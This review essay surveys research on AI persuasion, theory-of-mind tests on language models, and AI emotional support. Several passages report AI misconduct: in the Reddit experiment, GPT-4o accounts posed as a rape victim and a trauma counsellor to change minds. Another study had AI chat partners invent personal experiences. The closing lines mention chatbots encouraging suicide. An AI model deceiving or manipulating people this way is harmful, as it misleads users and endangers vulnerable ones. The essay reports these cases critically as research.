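There is little sign of AI's persuasive power in public life. Tadepalli looked for it in the 2026 US midterm elections and found almost none. One campaign used chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand contacted. Foreign propaganda shows the same pattern. In OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

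Tadepalli also points out that Republican groups, which paid for most of the AI-generated advertising, did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because polls go wrong for many reasons and an advertisement with AI-generated pictures doesn't test persuasion through conversation. The reply rate measures a step that the experiments skip, since their participants were paid and had already agreed to talk. A canvasser on a doorstep first has to get people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

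A figure from Chen and colleagues is often used to make this point. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of the August 2026 *Science* news feature *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?*, reported that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure is real, but this description of it is not quite accurate.

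In March 2025 Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with an AI. It appeared on the screens of 8,253 users. Of these, 248 went on to the survey, 102 typed at least one message to the chatbot, and 73 typed at least two. Most of the other 8,180 scrolled past the advertisement, as people usually do, so their absence doesn't show that they would all refuse to talk politics with a machine. An earlier advertisement that didn't offer the dollar did worse. The table uses the effects measured in their experiment to estimate how far each advertisement would have moved the average person who saw it.

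| | With $1 | Without payment |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advertisement | 8,253 | 14,523 |
| Conversations | 73 | 55 |
| Conversations per person | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Average effect at once, if a conversation adds 13 points | 0.11 points | 0.05 points |
| Average effect after five weeks, if 5 points remain | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |

(The unpaid count includes people who typed only one message, so it makes that advertisement look better than it was.) An effect of a tenth of a point would be too small to see in an election result. We would expect to see no effect in the midterms even if the AI were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, so the lack of a visible effect is not evidence that the experiments are wrong. The elections show that a machine can be very good at persuading people who talk to it and still have almost no influence.

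Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for a video advertisement that viewers can't skip. Simon cites these figures as a sign that persuasion has become "dirt cheap", at least in theory. But the comparison depends heavily on how much of each method's effect in the experiment would survive in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts this about the video. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. They acknowledge both assumptions. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot was also no more persuasive than the videos in their experiments, although these used models from 2024 and early 2025.

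Even an AI twice as persuasive would raise the average effect of the paid advertisement only from 0.11 to 0.23 points. Voters may also resist more when an election is near. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is a large effect for a six-minute chat, but much smaller than the effect of similar conversations about policy. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* raises the possibility that people see an AI in a scientific study as neutral, but they would hardly see one paid for by a candidate that way.

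### When people want to talk

The best evidence that AI can persuade people outside a paid study comes from an experiment that many people think should never have been run. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post under invented identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The forum's users didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Linch, the AI's accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Some of their success may have come from these lies, which an honest person couldn't use. The setting was also unusually favourable, because everyone who posts an opinion there has asked for counter-arguments.

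Linch still rates AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and that of the median professional. This rating covers much more than the contests with experts did, including building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what whole groups believe and even founding religions. Nobody has run a controlled comparison on most of these. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, although by the arithmetic above that lack is mostly evidence about reach. For the narrower skill of changing someone's mind in a typed conversation, the experiments are the better guide, and AI outperformed the professionals in them. For that skill only, the results fit the 2023 forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman persuasion would come early.

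Speech could make machines more or less persuasive than text does. A canvasser can hear a voice soften, and a talking machine can't deliver 294 words in a second. The Russian newspaper article *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (Век, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans to argue about politics. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the outcome depended on the topic and the person. A fair test of Frey and Osborne's claim would compare such a program with experienced human callers.

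It may be harder for a machine to out-persuade a friend or a family doctor than a stranger. All the human persuaders in the contests were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

Chatbots may be acquiring some of that advantage. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics, and no campaign has to pay these users a dollar to start. The 0.9% figure therefore doesn't measure the influence of a chatbot that someone already consults every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, or whether each would fade like those of the single conversations in the experiments.

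## 2022 to 2026: Theory-of-mind tests on language models

In the persuasion experiments, information about the listener hardly helped the models, so their success is weak evidence that they can work out what someone else believes. Psychologists have tested that ability in children since the 1980s by telling them a short story and asking what a character thinks. Since 2022, researchers have given language models similar stories. GPT-3 did little better than guessing. By 2025 the best models made almost no mistakes on the classic stories, but researchers still disagreed about what this meant.

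### The false-belief task

In a false-belief task, a character believes something that the reader knows is false. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) used two kinds. In the first, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, so she should think it contains chocolate. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. When John returns, he should look for the cat in the basket. Three-year-olds usually say he will look in the box, because they know the cat is there.

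A correct answer proves little by itself, because the task is famous and a model's training data probably includes many versions of it with answers. A model could also follow a crude rule, such as naming the place where the cat isn't. To rule this out, researchers add control stories, in which a small change makes John's belief true. The table shows the original story and three controls that Kosinski later added.

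| What happens | Where the cat ends up | Where John will look | Answer from the crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is out when Mark moves the cat | Box | Basket | Basket |
| John watches Mark move the cat, then goes out | Box | Box | Basket |
| John is out, but Mark phones to tell him and John believes it | Box | Box | Basket |
| John is out, and Mark plays with the cat and puts it back | Basket | Basket | Box |

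The crude rule works for the first story but fails for the other three. Kosinski also swapped the basket and the box in each story, so a model biased toward the word "basket" would fail too.

### GPT-3 in 2022

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest models, on computer-generated stories in which people move objects. GPT-3 correctly answered 90% to 100% of the factual questions, such as where an object really was. On questions about what a character believed, it never scored above 60%, and guessing would have scored 50%.

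The researchers also asked GPT-3 about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Its best score was 55%, more than 30 percentage points below people's, and it often mixed up the people in the question. In one question, Aubrey earns money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the model has to choose what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a holiday, which Aubrey might do, but the right answer was to thank Aubrey.

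Large versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than small ones, so Sap and colleagues predicted that making models bigger would probably not be the most effective way to give them social intelligence. They blamed the training text, which is mostly articles and books for a general reader. Such writing leaves out what everybody knows and focuses on the main character. Unlike a conversation, it also doesn't show whether the reader understood.

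This forecast is hard to score because developers made later models bigger and also trained them in new ways, so the improvement doesn't show what size alone would have done. But language models passed the classic tests within months, so anyone who took the results to mean that this was years away was wrong.

### Why GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%

Kosinski's preprint appeared four months later. Research assistants who did not know what he hoped to find had written 40 new stories, 20 of each kind. To solve a task, a model had to correctly answer three questions about a story and three about its reversed version. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 95%, according to a March 2023 update. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language.

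In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), GPT-4 solved only 75% of the tasks, mainly because the scoring had become stricter. After comments from reviewers, Kosinski revised the stories and added the three controls. Each task now consisted of eight stories (the original, its controls and the reversed versions of all four) with two questions about each. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve the task.

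These changes lowered GPT-3.5's score far more than GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 60% with the revised stories, and to 20% with the controls. Much of its original success must therefore have come from something other than tracking the characters' beliefs, and the preprint's 90% was badly misleading.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, each of which required 16 correct answers. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have answered about 98% of the individual questions correctly, because 0.982^16 is about 0.75. Its mistakes were probably concentrated in certain stories, so the true figure was probably lower. Kosinski compared the 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, which may be unfair to GPT-4 because the children in earlier studies were usually scored more leniently.

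### Ullman's altered stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to the first preprint by changing details in two of its stories. When the popcorn was in a transparent bag falsely labelled as chocolate, GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was chocolate. When Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself, the probability was still 87%. In the other story, Mark moved the cat himself, but when asked where he thought it was, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong place a probability of 99%.

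Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but completely fails at 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply, because it has probably memorised the small ones.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had selected two of the 40 stories and presented eight failures, which can't show how often a model fails. He added that a model that fails with a transparent bag might understand beliefs but not transparency. Both points are fair, but Kosinski's own controls later supported Ullman's conclusion about GPT-3.5.

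GPT-3.5's answers were also sensitive to details unrelated to the story. Ullman withdrew one reported failure because it depended on an accidental double space before a sentence. With a single space, the model answered correctly.

### How people do on the same tests

Ullman assumed that his changes would not confuse anyone who had a theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The researchers also confirmed that GPT models did badly on the altered stories. The volunteers had a theory of mind, so failing an altered story can't prove that a model lacks one.

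Strachan and colleagues tested 1,907 people in total, with about 50 taking each of the main tests, and compared them with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. They wrote new items for the published tests to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers. People and models made almost no mistakes on the ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters in the "strange stories" say things that aren't literally true.

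GPT-4 did worse than people on stories about a faux pas. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains in her house. Her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't specify what Lisa knew, which is strictly true. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 chose the expected answer every time. It could apparently make the inference but usually didn't give it as a definite answer.

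LLaMA2-70B outperformed people on the original faux pas test, but further experiments suggested that it was simply inclined to say that the speaker didn't know. The original test had therefore made GPT-4 look worse than it was and LLaMA2-70B look better, which became apparent only when the question was changed.

### The altered stories and the models of 2025

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The four were GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All of them were perfect on the classic false-belief stories. Ullman's stories had been online for years by then, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on the same changes.

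| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the right answer (Ullman) | Average score of four reasoning models on new stories (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The package is transparent | 0% | 94% |
| The character can't read | 0% | 81% |
| A friend has said what is inside | 2% | 94% |
| The character wrote the false label | 10% | 88% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 0% | 100% |
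| The containers in the room are transparent | 0% | 13% |
| The object is on the containers instead of in them | 0% | 0% |

The new scores give half marks for partly correct answers. The failures of 2023 had mostly disappeared. Claude did worse with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe his own label, but it changed its answer when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do, rather than giving them a new kind of social ability.

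The last two rows look bad for the models, but I would be careful with them, as would anyone who reads the stories.

In one test, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back and enters the room, and the model has to say where he will look for the flower. The expected answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. In Ullman's version the character looks around the room first, but de Haan and colleagues left out that step and kept the statement that he doesn't know what happened, so a reader could reasonably answer that Adu will start with the chest.

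Still, Claude's reasoning shows how a familiar pattern can mislead a model. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and immediately gave the classic answer. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't picture the scene. If so, the models lacked knowledge about seeing, not about beliefs.

### Conversations, nested beliefs and actions

Newer tests are less like the stories psychologists use to test children. In FANToM, people join and leave a conversation, and the model must track who heard what. It gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Kim and colleagues (2025) for models released up to early 2025. On the strictest measure, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 44%, GPT-4o scored 11%, and Llama 3.3 scored zero. These figures are too old to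 describe current models, but they show that a model could pass the classic task and still lose track of a conversation.

The same results include a reworded version of the moved-object stories that Sap and colleagues had used.

| Model | Character missed the move (false belief) | Character saw the move (true belief) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
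| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4o tended to name the object's current location, and o3-mini its old location, whatever the character had seen. On a test with only false-belief questions, o3-mini would have scored almost perfectly. The models that de Haan and colleagues themselves tested were much better at recognising when a character wasn't fooled, so this bias had probably shrunk by late 2025.

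Other tests concern beliefs about beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob believes about Carol. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4, a 2023 model, matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth level of nesting. People rarely need six levels, and a question that long also tests memory for its wording, so the sixth-level result may have little to do with social life. De Haan and colleagues used stories with up to five levels. Claude answered every question correctly with reasoning switched on, and GPT-5 made only one partial mistake.

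GPT-5 was less consistent on *OmniToM* (2026), a test that involves explicitly modelling characters' beliefs. Its scores ranged from about 73 to 96 out of 100 across categories.

Models can fairly easily predict a character's action from a belief when the story gives the causes of that belief. On BigToM, a set of short stories about what characters see, want and do, nearly every model in Kim and colleagues' results scored above 93%. Inferring what a person believes and wants from their actions is harder. In a test that asks models to do this from descriptions of what someone does around the house, the high-effort version of o1 got 95% of the questions about beliefs right, but only 59% of those about goals.

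Models have had more trouble when they have to act on what others know. In the game Decrypto, a player gives clues that a teammate should understand and an opponent should not. In a study that first appeared in 2025, Lupu and colleagues found that language models did worse at this game than both people and simple programs that compare the meanings of words. Newer models may do better. Cicero did something similar in Diplomacy, but its developers had built a separate component to predict the other players. Researchers have also begun to test whether a model can plan how to change someone's belief. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a persuasion game, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests actions as well as words.

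### Evidence from inside two models

Answers alone can't show how a model arrived at them, so Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and Qwen has 1,920 of them. The researchers measured what each head contributed:

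1. They gave the model two stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice sees a food truck move to another street.
2. They recorded the output of one head at the end of the first story and substituted it for the same head's output at the end of the second.
3. They measured how far this changed the model's preference between the two streets, and repeated the procedure for every head.

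Two largely separate groups of attention heads mattered. Those around layers 29 to 35 detected whether Alice's belief was out of date, regardless of which street was the right answer. Those in later layers then retrieved the name of the street.

Sahin and colleagues repeated the experiment with stories about photographs. If someone photographs the truck before it moves, the picture shows the old street, but nobody in the story has to believe anything. They also used short Python programs. After `b = a.copy()`, b is a separate copy of the list a and stays the same when a changes, whereas after `b = a`, b changes too. The copied list is a little like Alice's belief, since both stay the same when the thing they were based on changes.

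Mostly the same attention heads were involved in all three cases. Across all the heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code. The researchers then added the signal that marks a photograph as out of date to 22 of these heads while the model read a story about beliefs. This shifted its answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. The signal from code had about three quarters as much effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, and on questions about code the belief signal had only 36% of the code signal's effect.

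This is hard to explain as the model memorising stories about Sally and her marble. But the mechanism isn't specific to minds, and Qwen seems to use it to track anything that can go out of date. In people, by contrast, brain scans suggest that one region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though some researchers dispute this.

The stories were simple and followed three templates, and Sahin and colleagues accept that the model might still be using some very abstract template. They haven't ruled out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs, and they haven't tested wants or intentions. They also haven't tested a character who gets new information after the change, which is Adu's situation when he walks into the room and could see the flower.

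### Do models track beliefs or match patterns?

The case that models track beliefs in a general way has become much stronger since 2023. GPT-4 solved most of Kosinski's tasks with all the controls in place, and reasoning models now pass most of the altered tasks that GPT-3.5 failed. They do well on tests of irony and nested beliefs as well as moved objects, and in at least two models, researchers have found a mechanism that works for more than one kind of story. Kosinski also points out that people seem to develop theory of mind partly by hearing stories about other people's mental states. It is therefore not obvious that learning from stories should count as cheating when a model does it.

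Sceptics can now accept that language models pass theory-of-mind tests and still question what passing shows. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, summarise a series of successes on tests designed for people. Ullman had argued in 2023 that a test can be valid for children but not for machines. A four-year-old has heard relatively little language and has few ways to pass except by thinking about what the character in the story knows, whereas a model has read vastly more, probably including the test and decades of discussion about it. People also judge behaviour partly by what produces it. Ullman's example is a recorded message that says "have a nice day", which people don't feel rude for ignoring.

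Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suspect that developers may have trained newer models directly on false-belief tasks. They argue that a model trained this way should see false beliefs where there are none whenever a story resembles the classic ones. This is what o3-mini did, and what Claude did with the flower. The error is not decisive evidence of such training, though, because Strachan and colleagues' volunteers also failed half of the altered stories without having been trained on false-belief tasks.

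This dispute is partly about what "theory of mind" means. If it means reliably working out what people believe, the method matters only because it affects how well the ability carries over to new situations. On that definition, the evidence shows that the better models do more than the crudest kinds of matching, such as recalling memorised answers or applying a fixed rule. It doesn't show that they can follow beliefs through a long, messy situation as well as people can.

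Unfamiliar stories could help show whether models match patterns or track beliefs. Models that match patterns should do worse as stories become less like published ones, even when people find the new stories no harder. If models track beliefs, they should struggle with the same things as people, such as too many characters or changes of mind. Pang and colleagues call for tasks with radically different patterns. A fair test would give the same tasks to people, since Ullman's changes turned out to be harder than they looked. A program called ExploreToM generates varied stories by combining entrances, exits, conversations and moved objects. GPT-4o got only 9% right on stories selected to be difficult for models, but it is a 2024 model.

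Researchers could also disable the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found, then test the model on such stories or on a game like Decrypto. If its performance collapsed only when it had to keep track of what others knew, that would be strong evidence of a general ability. If only its answers to classic stories got worse, the mechanism would be much narrower than it looks.

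## 2023 to 2026: Empathy and emotional support

Comforting someone requires understanding their feelings as well as their beliefs, and responding in words they find kind. Since 2023, psychologists have compared language models with people on both skills, usually in writing and one message at a time.

### Doctors and ChatGPT on a Reddit forum

In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues collected questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 comparisons and rated its answers more empathetic.

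The study's design could not show that ChatGPT has a better bedside manner than doctors. The patients never rated the answers, so the study did not measure whether they felt understood. The doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, and a doctor who writes a short, hurried reply there may be much warmer to a patient in person. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) points out that ChatGPT's answers were also significantly longer. The raters may have favored them partly for their length.

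### Emotional-intelligence tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six models on five published tests. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions ask what to do about a feeling. In one of these, a colleague who has just lost his job is crying in front of the test-taker, who has a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he has calmed down a bit and telling him that the meeting is extremely important.

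The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for people in the studies that first tried out the tests. Every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human average, which would put it ahead of roughly five people in six.

The human test-takers were mostly university students and online workers, who may not have tried very hard. The right answers came from experts or psychological theories, which gives an advantage to a program trained on psychology textbooks. It is also easier to choose the answer a theory supports about a crying colleague than to deal with a colleague who is crying.

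Memorisation is a smaller worry here than it was with the classic false-belief stories. Some of the tests are online in full, but the models also scored 86% on one whose questions are under copyright. Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Only 12% of its scenarios closely resembled an original one, and the 467 people who took both versions found them about equally hard. Their scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46, which is modest for tests meant to measure the same thing, so the new questions weren't perfect substitutes.

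Unlike the emotion-recognition programs of the 1990s, these models could also connect a feeling to its cause, at least when someone had written the cause down.

### Comforting strangers in writing

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked participants to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply from either a person or an AI. The researchers labeled each reply as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were true, the two effects cancelled out, and participants felt equally heard by the AI and the person.

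The human writers in that experiment had no training in comforting people, so Ovsyannikova and colleagues recruited five volunteers who answer calls at a Toronto crisis line. The volunteers and GPT-4 replied to the same ten descriptions of good and bad experiences, and other people rated the replies for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | Did raters know who wrote what? | AI's lead in compassion |
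|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of a group of online workers | 54 | No | 0.58 |
| 2 | The same | 98 | No | 0.65 |
| 2 | The same | 99 | Yes | 0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | 126 | No | 0.83 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | 121 | Yes | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis responders | 58 | Yes | 0.50 |

These differences are fairly large. The lead in the first experiment was 0.73 standard deviations. In the third, raters who didn't know who had written each reply preferred GPT-4's 74% of the time, and those who did know still preferred it 62% of the time. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

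The test hardly used the crisis responders' expertise. They comfort people by telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice and ask another question, but here they had to write a single message to someone who would never answer. Their replies did no better than those of the selected online workers, which suggests that their training gave them little advantage at this task. The professional canvassers who had to persuade strangers by typing had much the same problem. The raters were also judging messages to other people, and a message can look compassionate to an onlooker without comforting the person it is for.

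Another possibility is that the people made less effort. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* tested this for reappraisal, which means helping someone see a bad experience in a less painful way. Paying people to write better reappraisals made them spend longer on them but didn't narrow GPT-4's lead. Sidik (2026), in *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences*, describes research by the Harvard psychologist Amit Goldenberg in which people judged GPT-4's reappraisals to be better than 80% of those that humans wrote.

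### The label effect

Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply. The researchers told them that the reply came from either an AI or another participant. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

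In the first study, the difference in perceived empathy was about a third of a standard deviation (0.34). If you picked one participant from each group at random, the one who believed the author was human would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants and found a somewhat larger effect (0.47).

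The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* found that the label made almost no difference when the AI's reply focused on showing it understood the person's feelings. The label mattered when the reply claimed to share those feelings or to care about the person. Participants apparently accepted that a machine could understand them but not that it could feel for them, roughly the distinction between cognitive and felt empathy.

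Having a person involved doesn't necessarily remove the penalty. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared three labels on medical advice: human, AI, and a human working with AI. People found advice labelled as joint work no more empathic than advice labelled as the AI's alone. The labels didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so participants weren't simply marking down everything about it. Rubin and colleagues didn't use a joint label, but they found that the more participants suspected a supposedly human author of having used AI, the less empathic they found the reply.

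Clinical training doesn't seem to stop people from rating a reply as more empathetic when they believe a human wrote it. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports this effect among 84 graduate students in clinical psychology. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed clinicians read replies to letters in a Swedish newspaper's advice column. They couldn't tell GPT-4's advice from the experts', but they gave higher marks for empathy to replies they believed an expert had written.

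People sometimes benefit more from support because they know it comes from a machine. Across six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people worried less about being judged after getting support from an AI than after getting it from a person, and that this improved their well-being.

Hiding that a chat partner is a machine can also make it more effective for bad reasons. The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* describes an experiment in which people felt closer to AI chat partners than to human ones, but only if they believed the AI was human. The AI's messages contained more personal feelings and experiences, and participants opened up in return. A language model hasn't had a childhood or a divorce, so it can't honestly use this method.

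### People rate the AI higher and choose the human

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who replied to each participant. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI.

Participants in the first study read about an upsetting event, such as arriving to tell your father how much you care about him and finding that he has died in his sleep. They imagined themselves in the situation, then picked a card from one of two decks, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and received a reply that really did come from that source. Five research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the AI ones. Participants rated how empathetic the reply was and how comforted, cared for and validated it made them feel. They did this for twenty events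 in all.

The second study repeated this with students. The third used better human replies, written by the crisis responders from Toronto and by online workers whose replies had earned high ratings. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives and said whether they wanted a person or an AI to respond to each. They knew they would receive replies to two of the situations, and most came back within about a day to read and rate the replies.

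| Study | Participants | How often they chose the human | AI's lead in ratings, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online workers | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students, with better human replies | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online workers, with their own situations | 58.4% | 0.26 |

(The ratings in the first study are an average of six questions, and those in the others are for empathy alone.)

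People chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher, even though they knew who had written each one. Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox. Participants in the first three studies read up to twenty replies, so they had ample chance to notice which deck they liked better. If they had wanted only the best-written reply, they should have switched to the AI.

The preference was weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the first study, people chose the human over the AI 57.1% of the time, or about eleven times out of twenty. A quarter of the participants chose the AI more often than the human. People may sometimes have chosen the AI out of curiosity, since anyone choosing between two decks twenty times will probably try both. If so, their real preference for humans is stronger than the figures show.

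The ratings may also favor the AI, because people rated only the replies they had chosen and may have picked the AI for situations in which they expected it to do well. The AI's lead shrank from 0.83 to 0.18 when the human replies were better, and it had no reliable lead over good human writers on authenticity or on how connected people felt to the writer. All of these writers were strangers. Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people may accept clumsier comfort from a best friend because the friend knows them.

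The result is mixed for acceptance claims such as Colvin's, because these participants tended to prefer people but did not insist on them. The choice was also unusually easy, since both kinds of reply were free and equally quick. Outside an experiment, a chatbot will answer at three in the morning, when most friends won't. Even so, when Rubin and colleagues offered an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human, many participants chose to wait for the human. Some waited just so that a person would read what they had written, without getting any reply.

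### Anger, fear and sadness

In July 2026, Vivek reported in *AI is becoming the shoulder we cry on, and that worries me* that leading chatbots could outperform people at easing anger and fear. The finding comes from a paper in the journal *Emotion* by researchers at the universities of Manchester and Durham. They compared messages from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from ordinary people, all responding to everyday situations such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. According to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026), participants found the AI's messages more supportive for anger and fear, and the messages left people feeling calmer or happier. For sadness, the AI and the humans did equally well.

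The five studies had 1,233 participants, but not all the studies compared AI with people. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, describes a main comparison with 309 participants. Others took part in an analysis of the messages' strategies or in tests of why the AI's messages worked. The earlier version concluded that AI messages improved people's emotions more than human messages did, without an exception for sadness. The published paper's exception makes its claim narrower and easier to believe.

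Adding or removing sentences that acknowledged a person's feelings made no difference, though the researchers had expected that such sentences might explain the AI's advantage. Specific suggestions did make a difference, whether they came from an AI or a person. A person might recommend a walk or a cup of tea, while the AI would explain a breathing exercise step by step.

This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, who thought their AI did well because it offered emotional support and avoided making too many practical suggestions. But they asked whether people felt heard, and the Manchester team was also interested in whether people felt better. Advice may help people feel better without making them feel heard. Someone frightened before an operation may be glad of a breathing exercise, while someone who wants to talk about a dead parent may take advice as an attempt to end the conversation.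 This might also explain why the AI had no advantage with sadness, though the researchers did not establish this.

### From one message to a course of treatment

A therapist sees the same person for weeks or months and has to remember what happened last time and change course when something isn't working. There is much less evidence on whether language models can do this. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review from August 2026, found only ten studies in which models supported treatment. Five used written case descriptions, and only four were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the study before collecting new data.

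In the best-known trial, published in 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The chatbot therefore accounted for an improvement of around 3.5 points, which is still worthwhile. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

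Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it is a fair test of Colby's argument that a program would be better than no therapist, and it supports his argument much better than his own programs did. It doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because no therapists took part. People who have just started any treatment also tend to be more hopeful than people still waiting for it. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which doesn't happen when someone confides in an ordinary chatbot. Sidik mentions several documented cases of an AI encouraging a user to commit suicide.

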